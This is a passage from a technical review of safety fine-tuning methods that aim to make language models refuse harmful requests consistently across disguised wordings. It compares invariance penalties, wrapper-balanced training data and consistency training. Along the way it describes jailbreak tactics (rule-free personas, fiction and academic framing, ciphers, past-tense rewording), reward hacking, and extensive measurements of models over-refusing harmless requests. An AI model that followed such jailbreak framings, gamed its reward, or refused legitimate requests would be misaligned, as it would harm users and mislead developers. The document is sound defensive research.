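Total rewards run from −2 to 3.75, so the rewards for two forms can differ by at most 5.75. With two forms, V-REx can therefore push the better one towards higher risk only if λ is above 1/5.75, or about 0.17. With many forms the threshold can be lower, but not below about 0.09, which is more than 100 times AIR's coefficient. If V-REx used the same coefficient as AIR, the mechanism in the proof cannot explain its poor results, unless the training code scales the penalty differently from the equations. If V-REx used a much larger coefficient, a smaller one might have avoided the damage.

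If Wang and colleagues' explanation is right, V-REx should lower accuracy on the anchors in particular. The accuracy figures combine anchors and open-ended prompts, so testing this would require separate scores for the two.

V-REx's in-distribution safety score of 35.40% is also unexplained. The other methods' safety scores all correspond to whole numbers out of 104 groups, but 35.40% falls between 36 groups (34.62%) and 37 groups (35.58%). It could be an average over several runs, for instance. V-REx also does worse than plain GRPO out of distribution, where its scores don't have this problem.

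AIR may have gained a further advantage from the search for its coefficient. Wang and colleagues tested each value on both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution evaluations. If they used those results to choose the final value, they relied on out-of-distribution data that a developer facing an unknown form of request would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this kind of selection an oracle.

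An earlier experiment suggests that a weak variance penalty can help. In *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 7B on helpful and harmful prompts with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. During training, a classifier learned to divide the examples into two groups with rewards as different as possible, while the language model learned to earn similar rewards on both. The groups were not based on wording. For examples in the harder group, they also relaxed the usual limit on how far the model may drift from its starting point.

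GPT-4 compared the resulting answers to harmful prompts with those of a model trained by PPO with a fixed limit on drift.

| Coefficient of the variance penalty | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40.4% | 33.7% | 25.9% |
| 0.05 | 34.4% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| 0.1 | 37.0% | 37.4% | 25.6% |
| 1 | 27.4% | 35.7% | 36.9% |

This pattern fits the threshold calculation. For two groups of equal size, a coefficient of 0.01 would push the better group towards lower reward only if the groups differed by more than 100 points, whereas a coefficient of 1 would do so if they differed by more than one point. The researchers clipped the reward scores at 5, so a gap of more than 100 points was practically impossible, but a gap of more than one point was quite likely.

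Some of the benefit came from the flexible limit on drift. With a fixed limit and the variance penalty, the model won 35.2% of comparisons and lost 28.5%, a smaller lead. The full method did about as well as direct preference optimization, a simpler kind of training, winning 29.6% and losing 29.5%. GPT-4 judged which answer was better overall, so these results don't measure whether the model refused the same request in every wording. Still, they show that a symmetric penalty need not harm safety training, so the details about V-REx missing from the later paper matter more.

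### Do the anchors teach refusal?

A multiple-choice question lists the possible responses, so it mostly tests whether the model recognises what it should do. Zhao and colleagues found that a model can recognise harm and still comply, so a perfect score on the anchors would not guarantee that the model refuses open-ended requests.

AIR does not require the two skills to be the same, because it uses only the anchors' average reward. That average sets a target for how well the model should do on the open-ended version, while the judge still determines which answer is correct.

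This makes one of Wang and colleagues' experiments hard to interpret. They replaced the judge for open-ended answers with a crude rule that gave full reward to any answer containing a stock refusal phrase, such as an apology. They kept the reliable checks for the anchors. Models trained with plain GRPO and with AIR both learned to get nearly full reward under the rule, but a stricter judge rated the AIR model's answers as much safer. Wang and colleagues conclude that AIR transferred the reliable signal from the anchors to the open-ended answers.

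The equations do not explain how it could have done so. The crude rule gives the same reward to a real refusal and to an apology followed by harmful help, and AIR multiplies both rewards by the same Δ. When open-ended answers score above the anchors, AIR makes both kinds of answer less probable. This could keep the model from drifting too far towards empty apologies while it learns from the anchor questions, which both models trained on. Adding an ordinary limit on drift to GRPO would help test this explanation.

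AIR's small weight is similarly puzzling. In the forged note example, AIR changed the refusal's weight only from 1.414 to 1.418. It may matter more when all three sampled answers earn the same reward, because every GRPO advantage is then zero and AIR provides the only training signal. But that signal can favor unsafe answers. If all three answers are unsafe and correctly formatted, each still earns a positive reward of 0.25, so AIR makes them slightly more probable whenever the anchors score higher. Replacing Δ with a constant would show how much of the improvement depends on the anchors and how much comes from the extra signal.

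The model's hidden states are limited evidence that AIR taught it to recognise intent. The versions of a request moved about a sixth closer to their common centre, but Wang and colleagues measured distances only within each set of versions. If requests with different intents also moved closer together, the model would not have become any better at telling them apart.

### When the open-ended answer is better than the anchor

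Wang and colleagues say that AIR's effect on high-scoring open-ended answers protects against reward hacking, in which a model gets high rewards without doing what the developer wanted. An open-ended score above the anchor's could mean that the model is exploiting the judge's mistakes, or that it is better at refusing than at multiple-choice questions.

Suppose the anchors average 3 points because the model sometimes picks the wrong option, but all three of its open-ended answers are constructive refusals worth 3.75. Δ is then −0.75. Since the three rewards are equal, the GRPO advantages are zero, and AIR's term makes the best possible answers slightly less probable. The effect is tiny with a coefficient λ of 0.0008, but a developer who raised λ to get more consistency would also strengthen this effect. In experiments with different coefficients, accuracy fell when λ was too large, possibly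 in part for this reason.

The bonus for a constructive refusal applies to open-ended answers, so two forms can also have different average rewards even if the model makes the correct decision in both. AIR and V-REx would both penalize that difference.

### Harmless requests

All of the safety groups began as harmful instructions, so a model that refused every open-ended safety prompt could do well on that part of the test. The moral dilemmas and mathematics problems in the training mixture would discourage a model from refusing everything, but would not stop it from refusing harmless requests that come in a jailbreak wrapper or contain alarming words. Wang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so it is not known how much of AIR's safety gain came from making the model more likely to refuse harmless requests as well.

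This is a serious gap, because Wu and colleagues found that over-refusal remained very high when they only penalised variation. To test AIR properly, a developer would need to add harmless requests in the same wrappers and reward the model for answering them.

### Choosing what the scores should match

Developers face a similar choice of target when they train safety classifiers to give consistent scores. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) found in *Guarding the Meaning* that one classifier gave a plain apology and refusal a safety score of 0.98 but a differently worded refusal only 0.41. They trained six classifiers, without human labels, to give every paraphrase of an answer the same score.

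The simplest target was the average score of the paraphrases. Training towards it made the classifiers more consistent but tended to push all the scores towards "safe", which can hide harmful answers. Pinneri and Louizos therefore chose a target that depended on how the scores were spread. If a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest, they used the 25th percentile, so that those few could not pull the target up. If a few scored much less safe, they used the 75th percentile. In all other cases they used the 40th.

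Before training, at least one paraphrase changed the three larger classifiers' verdicts on about 52% of borderline answers. Training towards the average reduced this to 14%, and training towards the more cautious target reduced it to 29%. But relative to its starting level, accuracy on a separate set of human-labelled answers fell by 0.7% with the average and rose by 2.75% with the cautious target. The most consistent classifiers were therefore not the most accurate, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' main point that it matters what a model's scores are pulled towards.

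The benefit carried over only partly to unfamiliar styles, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. The share of answers with a changed verdict fell from 58% to 37% among those the larger Llama Guard 3 had confidently rated unsafe, but rose from 6% to 10% among those it had confidently rated safe.

### Invariance penalties in unlearning

IRM's own penalty has had some success in unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that it cannot give a harmful answer even if it does not refuse. The knowledge often returns when someone later trains the model on an unrelated task. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat such a task as an environment. Their method, invariant unlearning, calculates the IRMv1 penalty on data from that task and adds it to the usual unlearning objective.

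The researchers removed knowledge about biological and cyber threats from the open model Zephyr 7B, then trained it on six ordinary tasks, including mathematics and sorting news stories. They scored forgetting as one minus the model's accuracy on questions about biological threats. The middle columns give the average of this score over all six tasks and several points during this training.

| Unlearning method | Before later training | During later training | During later training, with IRMv1 | After retraining on 60 forgotten examples | After the same retraining, with IRMv1 |
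|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

RMU scrambles the model's hidden states for the unwanted material, and NPO trains the model to be less likely to produce it. The original model scored 0.36, so later training undid most of RMU's effect unless the researchers added the penalty. On a Llama 3 model, invariant unlearning matched a more elaborate method's average score of 0.70 after about two hours of training instead of about 124.

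The penalty may have worked without finding anything invariant. The researchers got these results with mathematics problems as the only environment, and using three environments gave slightly lower scores, 0.64 with RMU and 0.52 with NPO. With a single environment, IRM has no differences between environments to use. The penalty then only discourages solutions where rescaling the model's outputs would reduce its loss on mathematics. The researchers suggest that this makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change. Sharpness-aware minimization, which is designed to do that, protected the model better when they retrained it on forgotten examples, scoring 0.60 with RMU and 0.54 with NPO. These results show that the penalty can protect a model against later changes to its weights, which is a different problem from recognising a reworded request.

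### Invariance penalties in filtering text

A test of filters for toxic text is closer to the problem of rewording, because the filter must classify text unlike its training data. In *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023) studied systems that generate several texts and keep only those a classifier labels harmless. They trained classifiers on comments from a news platform and tested them on text GPT-3 wrote in response to various prompts.

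The researchers used GPT-3 to add grammatical mistakes to the toxic comments in the training data and to the harmless ones in the test data, so a classifier that learned to associate mistakes with toxicity would fail the test. With ordinary training, the classifier was right only 6% of the time. A strong V-REx penalty, with environments based on the number of mistakes, raised its accuracy, but only to 16%.

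When the differences between the training and test texts were real, the researchers did not know which shortcuts mattered. They tried three invariance penalties and several ways of dividing the comments into environments, including by date and by how often a comment mentioned identity groups. No method was significantly better than ordinary training when they chose the penalty's strength using only the training environments.

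The results improved when the researchers could use examples from the test distribution to choose the penalty's strength. On text from prompts that asked GPT-3 to imagine heated arguments, V-REx reduced the loss from 1.02 to 0.69 when comments were divided into environments by how toxic they seemed from information other than their text. Dividing the comments at random gave a loss of 1.04. On text from the other set of prompts, which came from sentences found on the web, even choosing the strength this way gave no significant improvement.

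## Is it enough to add reworded requests to the training data?

If a model answers harmful requests when they are worded a certain way, a developer can collect harmful requests with that wording, pair them with refusals and train the model on them. This usually works for that wording and needs no invariance penalty. How it affects other wordings, and harmless requests with the same wording, depends on the rest of the training data.

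### Covering one known form

In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had answered 74% of their harmful requests when they were reworded in the past tense. They paired 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 requests with a stock refusal and kept the other 50 requests for testing. They also mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. Refusals made up between 2% and 30% of the data, with roughly 19,300 ordinary conversations at 2% and 900 at 30%.

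| Share of refusals in the data | Direct requests answered | Past-tense requests answered | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0% | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 0% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 61% |

When refusals made up 5% of the training data, putting a request in the past tense no longer got around the model's refusals, but the model refused seven times as many borderline requests as before. The model trained with 2% refusals was a better compromise than Llama-3 8B, which resisted past-tense requests about equally well but refused about three times as many borderline ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve the trade-off.

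The refusals carried over to new intents, since none of the 50 test requests had appeared in training. The researchers did not test the retrained models on the future tense or any other rewording, so it is unknown whether the refusals also carried over to new forms. The models may have learned to distrust questions about the past in general, because all the refusals in their new training data were replies to such questions. The borderline requests would not reveal this, because they match the harmful ones in topic but not in tense.

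Andriushchenko and Flammarion acknowledge that no developer can include every possible rewording. They note that safety training in English often carries over to other languages, and they suggest that models represent a request similarly across languages but differently across tenses. But *Mood Matters* found a stable representation of harmful intent across grammatical forms, so the problem may instead be that this representation doesn't reliably lead to refusal.

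### Harmless requests in the same disguises

To keep a model from treating a form as a reason to refuse, a developer can also train it on harmless requests in that form. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) did this with the WildJailbreak dataset in *WildTeaming at Scale*. They found about 5,700 distinct jailbreak tactics in logs of real chatbot conversations, then had language models disguise both harmful and harmless requests by combining several tactics at a time. The dataset has about 50,000 plain harmful requests, 50,000 plain harmless ones, 83,000 disguised harmful ones and 79,000 disguised harmless ones.

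They then trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary examples plus different parts of WildJailbreak.

| Safety data | Plain harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Disguised harmless requests refused | XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Disguised, harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 54.8% | 7.2% |
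| Plain and disguised, harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% |

The model trained only on disguised harmful requests refused more than half of the disguised harmless ones but still answered about a third of the plain harmful ones, so it had evidently learned to refuse requests because they were disguised. This did not show up on XSTest, where the model refused slightly fewer of the plain questions than it had with no safety data. Training on all four types of data almost eliminated the problem, and the model answered only 1.5 percentage points more of the disguised harmful requests than it had when trained without harmless ones.

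The disguises in this test came from the same process as those in training. On jailbreak templates that people had written and shared elsewhere, the model trained on all four types still answered 14.0% of harmful requests, compared with 66.0% without safety data. Just 2,000 safety examples brought a large improvement, but Jiang and colleagues needed up to 60,000 to get more than 95% of decisions right.

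Over-refusal was a bigger problem in a smaller experiment. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) measured how difficult each of 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak was for a particular model. They sampled 64 answers to each prompt and had three safety classifiers vote on whether each answer was harmful. They kept the prompts that produced both harmful and safe answers, about 2,400 for each of two Llama models. They trained each model on the hardest half, using one of its own safe answers to each prompt as the target. For comparison, they also trained on a random half, and on both halves alternated with an equal number of disguised harmless prompts.

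| Training data | 8B: harmful answered | 8B: disguised harmless refused | 3B: harmful answered | 3B: disguised harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half and harmless | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half and harmless | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

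When the training data were all harmful, refusal of harmless prompts that looked like attacks rose from 14–22% to 74–94% across both models and two test sets. Refusal of plain harmless prompts rose from about 5% to 32–55%. Training on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts had a far smaller effect, so the harmful examples caused most of the increase.

Adding disguised harmless prompts recovered only part of the loss, and it could reduce safety more than the table shows. Before training, the 8B model answered 3.2% of the disguised harmful prompts in another collection, WildGuardMix. Training on the hardest half cut this to 0.3%, but adding the harmless prompts brought it back up to 2.9%, undoing nearly all of the improvement. Training on the random half plus the harmless prompts left it at 4.4%, higher than before training.

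Gupta and colleagues' result probably differs from Jiang and colleagues' partly because Gupta and colleagues used about 1,200 disguised harmless requests, while Jiang and colleagues used 50,000. The way Gupta and colleagues chose prompts may also have contributed. They chose harmful prompts for their difficulty but kept a harmless prompt only if the model answered it at least once in four tries. This removed about 9% of the harmless prompts for the 8B model, and those were the ones it most needed to learn to answer.

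Developers can lose difficult harmful prompts from the training data in the same way when a model writes its own training answers. *Safety for Whom?* instructed a model to refuse harmful prompts and kept only replies that a classifier accepted as refusals. One attempt per prompt left 19.88% of prompts with no usable refusal. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced that share to 0.20%.

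### The same seven wrappers for every request

WildJailbreak includes disguised harmful and harmless requests, but it does not put each request through the same set of disguises. Wu and colleagues' method, Wrapper-Based Intent-Form Augmentation (WIFA), puts 250 harmful requests from AdvBench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca in the same seven kinds of wrapper. Four present the request as academic work, fiction, safety consulting or a hypothetical discussion, two give the model a persona without rules, and one restricts how the model may word its reply.

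The data contain:

- 250 × 7 = 1,750 wrapped harmful requests
- 500 × 7 = 3,500 wrapped harmless requests
- 250 × 2 = 500 plain harmful requests, two versions of each.

One third of the requests in every wrapper are harmful, so the wrapper does not predict whether the model should refuse. The earlier worked example of IRM needed this equal proportion. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a safety classifier, applies the same principle to languages by including both harmful and harmless prompts in each one.

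However, a model trained on WIFA's data could still use two clues other than intent to decide whether to refuse. All 500 plain requests are harmful, so the absence of a wrapper predicts refusal perfectly. A wrapper's exact wording can also differ between its harmful and harmless versions, and if the differences are consistent, a model could use them to tell the versions apart.

Wu and colleagues also train the model to state the intent of each wrapped request before answering. The training target is the plain request, written between two markers, followed by the answer the model originally gave to it. If a user asks for a play scene that includes the full text of a forged doctor's note, the target begins with the plain instruction to write a sick note from a doctor the user never saw, followed by a refusal. Wu and colleagues already have the plain requests and the model's answers, so they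 do not need another model to write the targets or people to label each wrapped version.

### What each part of the data adds

Wu and colleagues removed parts of the data and retrained Qwen2.5 7B each time. They measured over-refusal on OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts and safety on five altered versions of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests: logical appeals, misrepresentation, slang, technical terms and a simple cipher. The third column below leaves the cipher out of the average.

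| Training data | Altered harmful requests refused | Without the cipher | Hard harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 22.1% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Harmful only | 38.7% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| Harmful and plain harmless | 40.8% | 47.7% | 72.7% |
| Harmful and wrapped harmless | 43.6% | 50.7% | 76.0% |
| Harmful and plain harmless, intents stated | 47.5% | 45.2% | 52.9% |
| Full WIFA data | 63.6% | 55.5% | 69.7% |

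The full data do far better on the headline average than any partial version. Stating the intents adds 20 points to the result for harmful and wrapped harmless requests. But about 16 of those points come from the cipher, where it raised the refusal rate from 15.2% to 96.4%. Without the cipher, the gain is only about five points.

The cipher results are hard to trust because they depend heavily on the judge. Before training, the model refused 10.2% of the encoded requests according to Qwen2.5 72B, which judged all the results in the table, but 97.7% according to GPT-4o. A small model probably can't read the cipher reliably and writes garbled text, which Qwen2.5 72B counts as an answer and GPT-4o counts as a refusal.

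Over-refusal remains very high with the full data, at almost 70%, though neither OR-Bench nor XSTest, the study's other test of over-refusal, measures whether the model stops refusing harmless requests in wrappers. That is the main benefit expected from this training. Jiang and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues measured it directly, but Wu and colleagues did not.

Simply adding more harmless examples did not reliably help. Wu and colleagues kept the harmful examples fixed and varied the number of harmless ones:

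| Harmless examples per harmful one | Altered harmful requests refused | Hard harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40.8% | 75.0% |
| 0.50 | 47.1% | 49.1% |
| 1.00 | 48.3% | 64.1% |
| 1.50 | 60.3% | 67.1% |
| 1.56 (full WIFA data) | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| 2.00 | 48.0% | 58.2% |

Safety rose 12 points from 1.00 to 1.50 but fell more than 15 points from 1.56 to 2.00, and it is hard to see why. Wu and colleagues used one random seed for their final training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

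### Training in two stages

WIFA-Boost, the first of two methods that build on these data, is meant to maximize safety. It trains the model on the full WIFA data, then on the same harmful examples and the 500 harmless requests in plain form, which the first stage lacks.

| Order of training | Altered harmful requests refused | Without the cipher | Hard harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
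| WIFA data only | 63.6% | 55.5% | 69.7% |
| WIFA data, then plain harmless requests | 63.7% | 56.8% | 56.0% |
| Both at once | 54.0% | 43.5% | 46.8% |
| Reverse order | 22.2% | 25.3% | 31.3% |

The second stage reduced over-refusal by almost 14 points without making the model less safe. Training on the same examples in reverse order left the model hardly safer than before any of this training, which suggests that the result depends on the order of training as well as on how well the data are balanced.

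On Qwen, WIFA-Boost had the highest safety average of all the methods Wu and colleagues compared. The next best was RATIONAL, which trains the model to reason about safety before it answers, at 59.0%. If the cipher is left out of the average, RATIONAL leads by 58.9% to 56.8%, though it also refused 87.9% of the hard harmless prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the cipher instead helps WIFA-Boost, which goes from seven points behind ordinary refusal training to three points ahead.

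### Making the decision consistent and correct

The other method, Anchored Group-Consistent Refusal Training (A-GCRT), aims for less over-refusal. It adds two penalties to supervised training on the WIFA data. At each step, it takes three wrapped versions of one request and calculates a score for each:

*s* = (highest score among words that begin a refusal) − (highest score among words that begin an answer).

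These are the scores the model gives to possible next words just after it has restated the request, so a positive *s* means that it leans towards refusing. If *s̄* is the average over the three versions, the total loss is

supervised loss + 0.3 × (variance of *s* + anchor),

where the anchor is max(0, 5 − *s̄*) for a harmful request and max(0, 5 + *s̄*) for a harmless one. The variance term resembles V-REx, except that it compares versions of a single request instead of average errors across forms.

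Suppose the forged note scores 6, 2 and 1 in three wrappers. The average is 3, the variance is 4.67 and the anchor is 2, so training pushes the scores closer together and higher. Now suppose the honest message to the boss scores 6 in all three wrappers, so the model refuses it every time. The variance is zero, so only the anchor, 5 + 6 = 11, penalises the mistake.

| Training on the WIFA data | Altered harmful requests refused | Without the cipher | Hard harmless prompts refused |
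|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 63.6% | 55.5% | 69.7% |
| With the variance term | 51.2% | 41.6% | 74.5% |
| With the anchor | 50.6% | 40.0% | 48.7% |
| With both | 46.7% | 34.0% | 17.4% |

The variance term alone made the model worse on both measures. The anchor alone reduced over-refusal considerably, but only the two together brought it below the 25.7% measured before this training. With GPT-4o as the judge, over-refusal showed a similar drop, from 23.2% to 16.6%.

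But A-GCRT lost much of the safety gained from supervised training on the WIFA data. Compared with the original model, refusal of altered harmful requests rose by nine points excluding the cipher, or by about 13 according to GPT-4o. Refusal of SORRY-Bench's original, unaltered requests fell from 66.4% to 63.4%. Refusal of XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 10.7% to 16.3%, so the improvement on OR-Bench doesn't extend to every kind of harmless prompt.

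The result also depends on the margin, which is the number 5 in the anchor. The model refused 29.3% of the hard harmless prompts with a margin of 2.5, 49.4% with 7.5, and 61.3% with 10. Wu and colleagues report that they fixed the margin at 5 before trying the others, so they did not pick the best result afterwards. Still, a larger margin also pushes the model harder to answer harmless requests, so there is no obvious reason for over-refusal to almost triple, from 17.4% at a margin of 5 to 49.4% at 7.5. Repeating the training with other random seeds would show whether 17.4% is typical.

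Over-refusal fell on Qwen but rose on the other two models, from 30.9% to 38.9% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 16.1% to 28.5% on Mistral 7B. The pattern was the same when Wu and colleagues repeated the training with harmful requests from a different dataset. For all three models and both datasets, A-GCRT still led to fewer refusals of hard harmless prompts than WIFA-Boost did.

A-GCRT is also limited by where it measures the score. During training, the training program supplies the correct plain request just before the model decides, so the two penalties teach the model to decide consistently once it has stated the intent correctly. In use, the model has to work out the plain request itself, and only the supervised part of the training teaches it to do that.

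### Attacks that were not in the training data

Wu and colleagues also tried 15 families of attack that they had not used as training wrappers, and two adaptive attacks that optimise text added to a request separately against each model. The table shows averages over Qwen, Llama and Mistral.

| | 15 unseen attack families | Adaptive, gradient search | Adaptive, random search | Hard harmless prompts refused |
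|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 47.2% | 47.1% | 49.6% | 24.2% |
| WIFA-Boost | 9.7% | 8.9% | 12.7% | 52.4% |
| A-GCRT | 12.4% | 21.8% | 21.3% | 28.3% |

This is the best evidence in the study that training on some forms can protect against others. Five of the 15 "unseen" families are not entirely new, because they give the model a persona or mode without rules, much as two of the training wrappers do. Without those five, the average success rate still fell from 39.5% to 9.5% with WIFA-Boost and 11.9% with A-GCRT.

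The past tense was another of the 15 families, so these results bear on the question the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment left open. None of the seven training wrappers was a past-tense rewording, yet the success rate of past-tense requests fell from 25.8% to 7.8% with WIFA-Boost and to 13.7% with A-GCRT. The transfer was uneven, and on Mistral A-GCRT reduced the rate only from 32.0% to 25.5%.

It is less clear that WIFA's structure caused the transfer. Wu and colleagues tested these attacks on the original models and on models trained with the two finished methods, but not on models trained with harmful examples alone. Gupta and colleagues' results show that such models can also resist attacks well, by refusing almost anything that looks like an attack. Over-refusal rose only slightly with A-GCRT, which counts against broad refusal as the explanation for the transfer, but harmless requests in the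 15 unfamiliar forms would be a better test.

Both adaptive attacks add text to a request, so they also do not test whether an attacker could reword it to make the model misstate the intent. All three models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues trained small add-on sets of weights, not the full models. A larger model might recognise disguised intents more easily, but the study cannot show whether it would.

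### Does stating the intent help?

WIFA's own comparison shows a modest effect once the cipher is left out, but another study reports much larger effects. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) trained models on 100 disguised harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. For each prompt, a stronger model wrote a short account of the intent behind it, followed by an answer. For the harmful prompts, the stronger model was also given the plain request. When the trained model is used, a marker at the end of every prompt makes it start by describing the intent.

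The table shows success rates for an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request.

| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Ordinary safety training | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| Instruction to analyse the intent | 32% | 89% | 60% |
| Training to state the intent | 19% | 22% | 40% |

Ordinary safety training did nothing to stop this attack, and telling the models to analyse the intent worked much less well than training them to state it. The intent training reduced refusal of harmless XSTest prompts on Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, whereas ordinary safety training increased it. Yeo and colleagues deliberately kept labels of safe or harmful out of the intent descriptions, so that a wrong label could not lead the model to refuse a harmless request. The defence was still far from complete, as a different attack,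 which optimises its prompt over up to 200 attempts, succeeded 49% of the time on Qwen.

The comparison with ordinary safety training changes two things at once, because that training used only plain harmful requests. Some of the benefit could therefore come from the 100 disguised examples. Two further experiments help to separate the effects:

- When Yeo and colleagues trained Llama to state intents using only the harmless prompts, attacks still produced very harmful answers. Learning to describe the intent is not enough if the model has never practised on disguised harmful requests.
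- When they gave the trained models' descriptions to the original models along with the attack prompts, GPT-4.1 mini resisted almost all of the attacks, and Llama resisted many more than before. Qwen improved less. A correct statement of the intent can therefore help even a model whose weights have not changed.

Together with WIFA's results, this suggests that stating the intent mostly helps when a model would refuse the plain request but fails to detect it when it is disguised. It helps less when the model would answer even the plain request.

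### Balancing the subject as well as the form

WIFA balances the wrappers but leaves another shortcut. Its harmful requests come from AdvBench and are about crimes and other harms, while its harmless ones are ordinary Alpaca instructions, such as a question about reducing air pollution. The subject and vocabulary of a request therefore predict refusal in every wrapper. A model that relied on them would refuse the hard harmless prompts in OR-Bench, which sound alarming. This may be why adding Alpaca requests did not reduce over-refusal. Xue and colleagues had the same problem with Alpaca in their study of refusal triggers.

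*Safety for Whom?* shows that such a shortcut can affect requests on subjects outside the training data. It trained Qwen3 8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. When the training examples were all harmful, the model's rate of unsafe answers fell from 26.26% to 0.14% on three general safety benchmarks that cover many other subjects. But its refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 2% to 74%, so much of the apparent gain in safety may have come from refusing indiscriminately.

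They then added the matched pairs, turning each harmful training prompt into a harmful paraphrase and a harmless request on the same subject. They tested the effect on 1,539 pairs built from separate prompts.

| | Without the pairs | With the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 91.88% | 87.72% |
| Harmless counterparts refused | 32.94% | 4.16% |

On this test, the pairs prevented about 443 wrongful refusals, but also 64 correct ones. That trade-off may be acceptable when the harm involved is political persuasion, but probably not when it is biological weapons.

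Subject-matched pairs and shared wrappers remove different shortcuts, so a developer could combine them by putting both requests from each pair in every wrapper. For the forged doctor's note and the honest message to the boss, seven wrappers and the plain form would give 16 prompts, half of them harmful. Neither the subject of sick notes nor the presence or type of wrapper would then predict refusal. The developer would still have to choose which wrappers and subjects to include, and the data wouldn't discourage shortcuts that nobody had thought to balance.

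## Can a model learn to treat a disguised request as it treats the plain one?

Consistency training pairs a plain prompt with a disguised version of it and trains the model to behave on the disguised prompt as it does on the plain one. If the model already refuses a harmful request in plain words, that refusal is also a suitable answer to every disguised version, so developers don't have to write new refusals.

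The target comes from a frozen copy of the original model, which reduces the risk that the model becomes consistent by refusing everything. A model that always refuses misses the target on any harmless request that the original model answered. But most of the experiments on refusal used only harmful pairs, and if the original model refused all of those requests, a model that always refuses meets every target.

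### Three ways to match a pair

Suppose a model refuses a plain request for a forged doctor's note 98% of the time, but only 20% of the time when the request comes inside a play scene. For simplicity, assume every answer begins by either refusing or agreeing to write the note. Let *x* be the plain prompt and *x*′ the play scene.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) has the original model answer *x*, then trains the model to give the same answer, *y*, to *x*′. It minimises

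−log *p*(*y* | *x*′),

where *p* is the probability that the model in training assigns to *y*. If *y* opens with a refusal, the loss on that opening starts at −ln 0.2 = 1.61 and falls to 0.02 once the model refuses the play scene 98% of the time. BCT is ordinary supervised training on answers that the model wrote itself. Researchers first used it against sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's mistaken opinion, and its name refers to the biasing hints in the altered prompts.

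At Google DeepMind, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which ignores the answer and matches hidden states. It minimises the average of

‖*h*(*x*′) − *h*₀(*x*)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. Here *h* is the hidden state of the model in training and *h*₀ that of the original model. In the toy model from the first section, a hidden state had one number for harm and one for form. If the plain request gives (1, 1) and the play scene weakens the harm signal and gives (0.2, 4), the squared distance is 0.64 + 9 = 9.64. Only 0.64 of that has anything to do with refusing.

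ACT had looked promising in a preliminary test. When the researchers copied the plain prompt's hidden states into a small model as it processed the biased prompt, the model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying a single layer raised the figure only to 65%. But training the model to match the hidden states at every token position made it unstable, so ACT uses only the ending that the two prompts share. That ending may be no more than the marker that closes the prompt if a wrapper adds text after the request, and a translation would share little more with the original.

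On-policy consistency training (OPCT) comes from Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. The model in training writes a fresh answer to *x*′, and a frozen copy scores that answer as if it were a reply to *x*. For each token *yₜ*, the difference is

δₜ = log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*′, earlier tokens) − log *p*₀(*yₜ* | *x*, earlier tokens).

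If the model starts writing the forged note, δ is ln(0.8/0.02) = 3.69, so training makes that opening less probable. If it refuses, δ is ln(0.2/0.98) = −1.59, so training makes refusing more probable. The average, weighted by how often the model does each, is 0.8 × 3.69 − 0.2 × 1.59 = 2.63. This is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree.

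The two output-based methods, BCT and OPCT, differ in which partial answers they train on. BCT uses only the one refusal that the original model wrote, so it doesn't train the model on how to continue if an attack gets it to begin by agreeing. OPCT covers that case too, because the frozen copy also scores the tokens that follow such an opening.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

Irpan and colleagues took harmful instructions from HarmBench and disguised each in several ways, including using role play and hiding it in a long list of harmless requests. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it refused the plain prompt and answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

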